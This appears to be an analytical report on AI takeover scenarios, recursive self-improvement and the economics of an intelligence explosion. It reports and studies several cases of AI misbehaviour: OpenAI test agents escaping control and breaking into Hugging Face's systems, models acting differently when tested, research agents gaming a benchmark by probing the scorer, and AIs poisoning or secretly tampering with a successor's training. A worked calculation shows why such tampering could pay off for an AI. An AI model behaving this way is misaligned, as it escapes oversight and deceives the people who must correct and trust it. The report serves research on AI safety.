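The main objection to every story in which AI improves gradually is that people would have time to respond. A slow catastrophe contains many small failures, and each is a chance to find the cause, change the law or stop using the system. People have often dealt with dangers that built up over decades. Governments took lead out of petrol and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. On this view, people would also act if AI took twenty years to become dangerous.

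Competition is part of the answer. In a 2019 post, Christiano predicted that some states will try to stop and will fall behind economically and militarily. In Toronto he described companies that see a problem and carry on because "if I don't do this, someone else will". He thought the situation would be especially dangerous if an adversary already had the technology when the United States decided that further development was unsafe.

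Competition is a good explanation for why one company won't stop alone, but a weaker one for why governments would fail to reach an agreement for twenty years. When progress is slow, a short pause sacrifices little, and negotiators have time to work out how to verify compliance. The agreement to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals is an encouraging precedent, but substitutes for those chemicals were fairly cheap. Carbon emissions may be a closer comparison for AI, because stopping is expensive and the benefits of continuing are immediate. Governments have known about that problem for decades and have dealt with only part of it.

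Dependence on AI is a stronger reply, because slow progress can deepen it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a world where people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AIs could stop them from taking it back, because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would be AIs that didn't want the change. A company that reaches superintelligence in a few months might still have it confined to one data centre. After twenty years of gradual progress, AI could be running the hospitals, the power grid and the army. The extra time gives people more chances to object, but acting on an objection would also cause more disruption.

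People could limit their dependence on AI by keeping staff who can do the work by hand, or by buying systems from several developers so they don't all fail at once. Christiano thought a serious effort like this might be very expensive. A bank that kept a second, human workforce would have higher costs than one that didn't, so dependence and competition reinforce each other.

The last reply is that misalignment may stay hidden. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can already recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. His 2019 post explains that this is hard to fix because, if people give more responsibility to AIs that seem honest and straightforward, seeming so becomes the best way for an AI to gain influence. Careful engineers could also make the problem harder to see. If they stop every small failure early, there may never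 be a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify an expensive response.

Whether the objection succeeds probably depends on this reply. People sometimes tolerate a danger they understand, but they can much more easily keep competing and depending on AI while the evidence is ambiguous. Twenty more years would give researchers time to develop ways of reading a model's thoughts instead of judging it by its behaviour. If those methods improved faster than AI's ability to hide things, most of the gradual takeover stories would fail at that point. Otherwise, the extra years would mainly produce more reassuring test results. *Gradual Disempowerment* would be largely unaffected, since its scenario doesn't involve a hidden motive.

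Christiano's advice assumes that extra time would help. He told the Toronto audience that "our brakes are not good enough", and that AI companies should slow down now until they have built the means to slow down later. He explained that slowing down meant not training bigger and smarter models, rather than giving up AI. He would have no reason to recommend this if he thought people would waste whatever extra time they got. Like Carlsmith, he doubts only that time will be enough by itself.

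### The Hugging Face attack

Chan and colleagues illustrated the risk of escape with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. The company had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own.

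The attack matters here because the models involved did not come from an intelligence explosion. Several of the stories above need AI that can escape containment, work together and cover its tracks, and the attack showed that AI can do this without being superintelligent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

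The incident is much weaker evidence about AI systems' goals. The agents were trying to get a better test score. That looks like the first part of Christiano's story, where a system pursues a number in ways nobody intended, and not the second, where a system seeks influence for its own sake. Booth reports that observers called the incident the first real case of loss of control, and that its immediate consequences were limited. People lost control of those agents for a while but could still correct or shut down OpenAI's models in general, and the agents were later investigated.

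METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what motives lay behind them and how training produced those motives. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack in this way. The slow-progress objection relies on this sort of correction. But Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in the subtitle of her post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

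Her worry makes sense given the agents' motive. An agent that only wants a high score has little reason to care what happens after the test, so it may do something conspicuous, such as attacking a well-known company. An AI that wanted lasting influence would have good reason to avoid that. We can therefore learn a good deal about AI that cheats from incidents like this one, but a long period without them would be very little evidence about whether an AI is waiting for a chance to gain influence.

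## If AI did improve itself, would loss of control follow?

Several accounts of catastrophe don't involve self-improvement. AI could also improve itself while people keep control, as happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Fast progress is therefore not enough for a story in which self-improvement leads to loss of control. Someone or something also has to build the stronger AI, even if the current one has reasons not to. Safety research has to fall behind, and the new AI's abilities have to give it power outside the laboratory.

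### Would an AI want a stronger successor?

Most takeover stories assume that an AI with its own aims would try to become more capable. The classic argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that any goal-seeking system will tend to improve itself unless its designers explicitly counteract the tendency. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot, which will play better chess from then on if it makes its algorithms more efficient. The same holds for almost any other goal. Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent this, because a robot that couldn't change its own code might build a second program to do the forbidden work.

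Omohundro described the main difficulty with this argument in the same talk. A change that subtly altered the robot's goals would make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. A robot that loves books might become one that burns them. Omohundro concluded that such systems would study themselves closely and protect their goals before changing anything, but he still expected them to go ahead with self-improvement.

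The law professor Peter Salib thinks many of them wouldn't. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a stronger AI threatens the AI that makes it for the same reasons that it threatens people. (Words like "want" and "fear" are shorthand here. Salib needs only that an AI acts as if it had goals.)

In Salib's example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips. During training it makes every clip by bending metal, so it learns to value bending metal rather than paper clips themselves. It then considers training a stronger successor with the same reward. The successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and learn to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but the first AI would have created a more capable rival for the world's metal.

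The AI can copy its reward function, a short piece of code, into the successor, but it can't copy the goals it actually learned, because neither people nor the AI can identify them in its weights. Salib concludes that aligning a successor would be about as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for us.

An AI could improve itself without new training, by making exact copies of itself or running on faster chips. Salib replies that an AI whose goal is "the metal that *I* bend" would create competitors by copying itself, and that training tends to produce such self-centred goals because it rewards an AI for what that AI does. This is plausible for a paper-clip machine, but less so for a model that learned to complete whatever tasks its users set. If its goals concern the state of the world, its copies are allies. Ord's "labour explosion" of more and more AI workers could therefore begin without much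 danger to the AI's goals.

### Could it solve the problem first?

Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognising the danger of a stronger AI, building one, and aligning it. If AI learns to align successors before it can build them, they pose no threat to it and it can improve itself without pausing. If it can build them before it recognises the danger, it will start improving itself, then stop once it understands the risk.

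Salib thinks AI will most likely be able to recognize the danger of self-improvement first, then build more capable AI, and only later align it. Anyone who has seen a *Terminator* film can grasp the danger, but few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI gained the abilities in that order, progress would level off around the human level, "at least if AIs have their way", and people would have a chance to solve alignment before AI did.

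The obvious reply is that a capable AI might solve alignment for itself. Salib answers that if aligning AI were easier than improving it, people would be about to solve alignment too, since they can already improve AI. This is a good answer if alignment is as hard for an AI as it is for people. It may not be, as Agent-4's advantages over its makers in *AI 2027* illustrate. Even with an imperfect solution, an AI would have reason to build a successor if it preferred that successor to whatever would happen otherwise.

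What would happen otherwise is usually that the company builds the next model anyway. Salib concedes that people could push AI to superhuman levels without any help from self-improving AI. That changes the choice an AI faces, because declining to help won't preserve its position. Suppose it expects a 5% chance that a successor trained without its influence will share its goals, and a 30% chance if it secretly interferes with the training. Suppose too that it has an even chance of being caught, which would put it back at 5%. Interfering still gives it

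0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%,

more than three times what it gets by staying out of the way. These numbers are invented, and a harsher penalty for getting caught could reverse the result. But they show how an AI's fear of its successor could become a motive for tampering with it.

Salib also considers whether AIs might act together to stop people from building stronger models. They could corrupt a research team's data, add bugs to its code, damage its hardware or produce false results. Salib suggests that such sabotage might save people from destroying themselves. But developers whose AI systems secretly sabotaged their research would already have lost a good deal of control over them, even if no superintelligence ever appeared.

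Salib gives a good reason to doubt that every capable AI would rush to improve itself, but much less reason to expect that nobody will build a stronger one, because companies make that decision and present models do the work they are given. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 had helped to train a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, at researchers' instruction. Either Sonnet 5 has no lasting goals that a successor could threaten, or it doesn't act on them.

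### Can AI do the safety research?

Sonnet 5's task was to make the stronger model *safer*. If AI can do this kind of work well, self-improvement might speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else.

The best-known test of this idea is an experiment from April 2026 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave Claude a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The weak teacher makes mistakes, and the aim is to get the strong student to perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

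(student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − teacher's result)

If the teacher got 60% of questions right and the student could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a score of 0.23 would mean the student got about 65%, and a score of 0.97 would mean it got just over 79%.

In the experiment, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

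The comparison somewhat favors Claude, because the two researchers were adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring. With unlimited attempts, an agent can find a method that suits the particular test, so results on new material are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

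Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. This was the test closest to real use, and the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one method and suspect that they applied it badly.

The agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. Others ran code to see whether it worked, when the task was to judge it with the teacher's help. Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, but they caught them and disqualified the results.

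### From one model to the next

In the broader August experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Its best methods closed from 26% (for flattery) to 96% (for gaming a reward) of the gap to a perfect score. They also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers. But each researcher had at most eight hours and no chance to revise, while Claude typically tried more than 150 methods for each problem.

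Chen and colleagues then gave Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the model to 65% on a combined safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

This is close to what an optimist about self-improvement would hope to see, with a weaker AI making its successor safer in under three days. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than its student, and it worked on ten problems that people had already identified and found ways to measure. Nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extended training on other tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), as the paper was more cautiously titled after revision, warns that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.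 The experiments on small models took about half an hour each, but some serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and testing a remedy for those would take much longer.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute think the harder problem is knowing whether the research is right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they imagine a chain in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe. They argue that the chain could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if the AIs doing the research aren't secretly working against anyone.

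Their main reason is that many questions in alignment research have no answer that anyone can check. A company can measure whether a new model writes better code, but it can't give the model a real chance to seize power and see what happens, so it has to run substitute tests and judge what they imply. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements. Training a model on their approval rewards work that looks right, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.

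AI also makes mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test can learn what the researchers are looking for. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers all find that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being badly wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false.

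Human researchers share assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, doubt that alignment researchers can rely on having their mistakes corrected in this way. Their view is too pessimistic about weaker systems, whose failures people can usually survive and study, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. It becomes more convincing as AI gets better at resisting correction.

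AI systems can also pass flaws to their successors through the training data they produce or select. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Screening could therefore miss the problem whether an AI "poisons" its successor on purpose, as Chan and colleagues fear, or passes on a fault that nobody noticed. Testing each model alone may not be enough either, since Anthropic has also published a study in which teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

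Self-improvement would strain this chain if, as Ord expects, it speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. If AI could instantly do nine tenths of the work in capabilities research but only half of the work in safety research, then by Amdahl's law capabilities research would go ten times as fast and safety research twice as fast. The company could respond by moving staff and computers to safety, or by holding back the next model until the assessment was ready. So safety research doesn't have to fall behind, but a company in a close race would have to give up some of its lead to keep it from doing so.

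### Invention is not adoption

Suppose safety research does fall behind, and a company ends up with a misaligned AI far more capable than its staff. That AI still has to affect the world outside the company's computers. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people who worry about superintelligence pass over this step too quickly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human direction.

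*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in the law journal Jotwell illustrates these stages with legal work. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Self-improvement would mainly speed up invention. The firms would still have to test the tool, retrain their lawyers and work out who is liable for its mistakes. In slides on the paper, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

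Narayanan said in 2025, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of paying ones, were using OpenAI's more capable reasoning models on a given day, although those models were already available to them. Narayanan doesn't think recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would "be an exception to these patterns".

Narayanan and Kapoor also split "intelligence" into capability, which is what an AI can do, and power, which is how far it can change the world around it. The post *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume a more capable AI will be more powerful, so they concentrate on making sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor instead think that power depends on what people allow AI to do, and that people can limit this through laws, institutions and the design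 of the systems around it. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they predict that control will stay mostly with people and organisations, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

This view doesn't require AI progress to slow down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them new supporters, since one product was little evidence for or against their thesis. An intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would refute it only if the results also spread quickly. In June 2026, their newsletter still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

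### Power that nobody has to hand over

Critics accept parts of this. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that AI can do well on tests and still be unreliable, and that safety-critical industries adopt it slowly. But it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change human life. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* objects that profit and the race between the United States and China will push companies and governments to remove whatever slows adoption.

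Adoption is also much faster inside AI companies, where self-improvement would happen. According to figures from Chan and colleagues, AI took over most of Anthropic's coding in about sixteen months. An AI company can use its own systems without waiting for cautious customers to adopt them, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow the feedback loop.

Cyberattacks are a more serious problem for the argument, because an attacker doesn't need its victims to adopt anything. A hospital that has never bought an AI product still has computers that an AI could break into. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems though nobody had given them access. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion applies well to power that people hand over to AI, but not to power that AI takes. Slow adoption may even help the attacker, because even if AI finds and fixes a security hole within an hour,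 the fix doesn't protect a hospital until the hospital installs it.

An AI that could break into computers would still be far from able to run the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological development very much, because running experiments, setting up supplies of specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* tentatively suggests that better AI will remove fewer of these obstacles than people often assume.

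Some of these obstacles would restrain a misaligned AI much less than they restrain a company. A drug company has to wait for a regulator's approval, but an AI secretly developing a weapon would not ask for it. The AI would still have to wait for cells to grow and equipment to arrive, and it would need people or robots to do the laboratory work. It could pay people who didn't know whom they were working for, but each purchase and recruit would give someone another chance to notice.

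An AI that has to take power in secret therefore faces more obstacles than one that people have already put in charge of laboratories, factories and weapons. The protection provided by the gap between capability and power depends on how much people have connected to AI by the time it becomes superhuman. If an intelligence explosion took six months, most hospitals, banks and armies would probably still be using older systems when it ended. The new AI would then control little of the physical world, but those institutions would be defending themselves with software from before the explosion.

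## What would make the feedback loop speed up on its own?

Progress could slow down even if AI did all of AI research. Every improvement gives a company more research labour but also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work to find. Economists have a standard equation for how these two effects balance in human research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that in AI research the extra labour could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and several later papers have applied the same equation to AI.

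### More researchers, harder ideas

Chan and colleagues write the equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- **A** is the quality of the software. The simplest way to think of it is as efficiency, so that if A doubles, an AI does the same work with half the compute. dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- **E** is the amount of research labour, human or AI.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.
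- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

More research labour raises the growth rate of A, while past progress lowers it. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate halves every time A doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In many fields, progress has kept a steady pace only because the number of human researchers has grown.

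Full automation links E to A. Suppose a company runs its AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. If better software halves the compute each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many, so E doubles whenever A does. Better software might instead make each AI more capable. Chan and colleagues assume this also raises the effective number of researchers in proportion to A, but they call the assumption "potentially questionable". Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

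Once E is proportional to A, each doubling of A multiplies the top of the fraction by 2^λ and the bottom by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λ ÷ β > 1

This ratio, r, is called the returns to research effort. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

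### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. That makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by

2^1.40 ÷ 2^1.01 = 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31,

so the next doubling takes 1 ÷ 1.31, or about 76%, as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace of software progress. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings, because 1.31^8.5 ≈ 10, and this takes about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

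The table compares this with three other cases. In the first, a human staff of fixed size does all the research and β is 1. In the other two, research is fully automated. One uses invented values of λ = 0.7 and β = 1, and the other sets λ equal to β.

| | Fixed human staff | Automated, r = 0.7 | Automated, r = 1 | Automated, r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
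| Second doubling | 9 months | 5.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Third doubling | 18 months | 6.8 months | 4.5 months | 2.6 months |
| Ninth doubling | 96 years | 2 years | 4.5 months | 16 days |
| All nine | about 190 years | about 9 years | 3.4 years | 17 months |

With r at 0.7, the loop slows down from the start, but nine doublings still take about 9 years instead of 190. Today's pace is faster, at 3.4 years for nine doublings, because companies add staff and chips every year.

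The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β. A λ of 1.40 is unusually high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that economists normally assume λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17.

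### Infinite progress by month 19

If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, even an endless series of doublings adds up to a finite time, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one. In this example, the total is

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months.

The model therefore predicts infinitely good software two months after the pace reaches ten times today's. Mathematicians call this a singularity, a point where a quantity goes to infinity at a definite time. By the thirtieth doubling, the software would be about a billion times better than at the start, and a doubling would take little more than an hour.

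Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The equation gives infinity because it has no ceiling on A and no minimum time for any piece of work. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can run only so fast. They also say that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. The model could still describe the early part of an explosion well, much as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run short of food. But knowing that r starts above 1 isn't enough to predict whether the acceleration would last for two doublings or twenty.

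### The jump at the start

The 17-month calculation leaves out the jump in the number of researchers, which could be the largest effect of full automation. It starts at today's pace, which a few thousand human researchers produce at each leading company. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

Their token-counting method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* by Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), who called their calculation speculative and said that the "digital workers" could do only a narrow set of tasks. The estimate counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that serves customers. If an expert-level AI needed a hundred times as many tokens as today's models to do a good day's work, the central figure of 20 million would fall to 200,000 researchers, still far more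 than any AI company employs.

Suppose a company goes from 2,000 human researchers to the equivalent of 2 million. With λ at 1.40, the equation implies that progress would become 1,000^1.40, or about 16,000, times as fast, and the first doubling would take 12 minutes. That is absurd, since training a leading model can take three months or more. But even in the table's r = 0.7 case, where λ is 0.7, the same jump would make progress about 126 times as fast. Progress would then slow down, but all nine doublings would still take less than a month in total. So if the equation held for such a jump, an intelligence explosion could happen with r below 1.

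There is little reason to trust the equation that far, since, as Chan and colleagues note, economists have checked it against growth of a few percent a year, not against a workforce that multiplies by a thousand. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual model leaves out a limit on how well people or AIs can divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. With a constant λ, going from 1 million to 2 million researchers speeds up research by the same percentage as going from 10 to 20. If research can be divided only so finely, most of the extra millions would have nothing useful to do, and both the initial jump and the later acceleration would be smaller than the equation suggests.

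### How long does one trip round the loop take?

In the equation, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In a real company, though, someone has to find an idea, test it, train a new system and deploy it before that system can help with research. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

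Adding a three-month delay to Chan and colleagues' r = 1.39 example stops the software from becoming infinitely good in finite time, but its growth still accelerates. Each AI does research for three months at the rate its own ability allows, and then the company replaces it with the improved version. With everything else unchanged, the software improves by 40% in the first round and by 170% in the eighth. After 21 months, when the software in the original example has already become infinitely good, the software with the delay is only about 40 times better than at the start. It is about 110 times better after two years and about 330,000 times better after three.

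Ord proves a general result. A singularity requires two things:

1. Generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time.
2. The improvements from all those trips add up to infinity.

If every trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, whether a month or a second, only finitely many trips can happen before any given date, so the total improvement stays finite however large each one is. Making each trip shorter than the last may not be enough to change this. If the trips take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length still grows without limit. If they take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, used that second pattern to imagine AIs working as researchers who doubled the speed of the computers they ran on, and so finished the next doubling in half the time.

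If trips around the feedback loop shorten fast enough, adding the same small improvement on each trip would still produce a singularity.

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. If AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would overtake every exponential curve but remain finite at every date. In the standard equation, however, faster-than-exponential growth always ends in a singularity. Ord thinks this is an accident of the equation's form, and that rapid growth without a singularity is more realistic.

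He doubts that generation times can shrink towards zero, because different loops have different minimum times. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, while improving how a model is trained takes months. An AI can rewrite some of the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the model good, and the gains would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed. Companies could shorten the slower loops by making training more efficient or by improving one model repeatedly instead of training a new one from scratch, but nobody has good evidence on how short those loops could become.

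If the time between AI generations has a minimum, Ord expects growth in an intelligence explosion to speed up while AI takes over the work from people and shortens that time to machine speeds, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. The acceleration could end long before AI reaches the limits of intelligence.

A feedback loop that doesn't speed up on its own could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it again, people would get a decade of progress every year, the speed Aschenbrenner forecast. Takeover stories that depend on people having too little time to react require that kind of speed, but they don't require a singularity.

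### When people still do part of the work

Full automation is the easiest case to model, but companies have not reached it yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) built a model that also works when people do some of the research. They ask when AI would contribute enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, with staff, training compute and other outside inputs held fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, a much stricter definition than Chan and colleagues' or the one in this report.

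In their main model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has a strength, which economists call an elasticity. It is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if the three strengths multiply to more than 1:

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

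The first term plays the same role as r. In Chan and colleagues' fully automated case, research effort rises in proportion to software quality, so the second and third terms multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. When people still do much of the work, a more capable AI may add much less to total research effort, in which case r has to be higher to meet the condition.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On past trends, raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15% better algorithms. They set the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. On these figures, the feedback loop speeds up on its own if a one-point gain increases research effort by more than about 15%. Anthropic's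 Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would be over this threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research more than 15% more productive.

### Are current systems over the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues don't think so. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

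4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or a gain of about 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, the total gain would have had to be roughly tenfold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, partly because it is self-reported. A July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes Thomas Kwa's argument that Anthropic's researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive with coding agents, judging by how much more code they produce. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. Both figures also measure how much faster people work. Research effort as a whole rises by less, because it also depends on compute for experiments.

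However, an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the most recent ones. As a hypothetical example, if the first eight points made researchers only 10% more productive, the last eight must have made them about 3.6 times as productive to reach a fourfold gain. That is more than 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues' model, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

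The threshold is uncertain too. If the returns to research were 1.5 instead of 1, each point would need to add only about 10%. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is a reasonable argument that AI wasn't driving a self-sustaining acceleration on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it is a poor guide to whether one has begun since.

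Crossing the threshold wouldn't settle how far the acceleration would go. Ord points out that no measurement of returns over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later.

### Growth spurts and narrow skills

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI research much more than others, which could produce a short "growth spurt". If training a model has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second, making that stage a hundred times more efficient cuts the total by just under half. Further improvements to it save almost nothing. Some methods also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would speed up while AI made these easier gains, then slow down unless AI learned to help with the rest of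 the research.

More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can make AI progress accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to do so by itself. The acceleration would be slower than a software explosion because companies have to build factories and data centres, so people would have more warning.

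An acceleration could also be narrow, because the software loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, but not at persuading people, running a company or doing biology. Cunningham and colleagues think that a self-sustaining acceleration in the near term would more likely be narrow than broad, concentrated in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Even a narrow acceleration might improve an AI's other abilities. For example, an AI that was only trying to score better on benchmarks might discover a way to learn any subject from far fewer examples.

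This matters for Bostrom's takeover story, in which an AI uses its skill at self-improvement to gain its other "superpowers". In a narrow acceleration, the AI might become extraordinarily good at writing software, and perhaps at hacking, without getting any better at manipulating people. A takeover that depended on recruiting human helpers would then need another explanation of how the AI learned to recruit them.

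## Do measured returns and limited compute allow an explosion?

The software feedback loop speeds up on its own if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1 and nothing else holds the research back. Estimates of r for AI fall on both sides of 1, largely because researchers disagree about how much a limited supply of chips would slow progress. Automation could give a company millions of new researchers, but it would have roughly the same number of chips for their experiments.

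### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. As Thorstad reports, keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Returns to drug research fell further. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

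Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't replenish the easy discoveries.

But the example of chips also shows that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1. When progress is steady, r is roughly the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times over those 43 years. An eighteen-fold increase in research is only about 4.2 doublings, so

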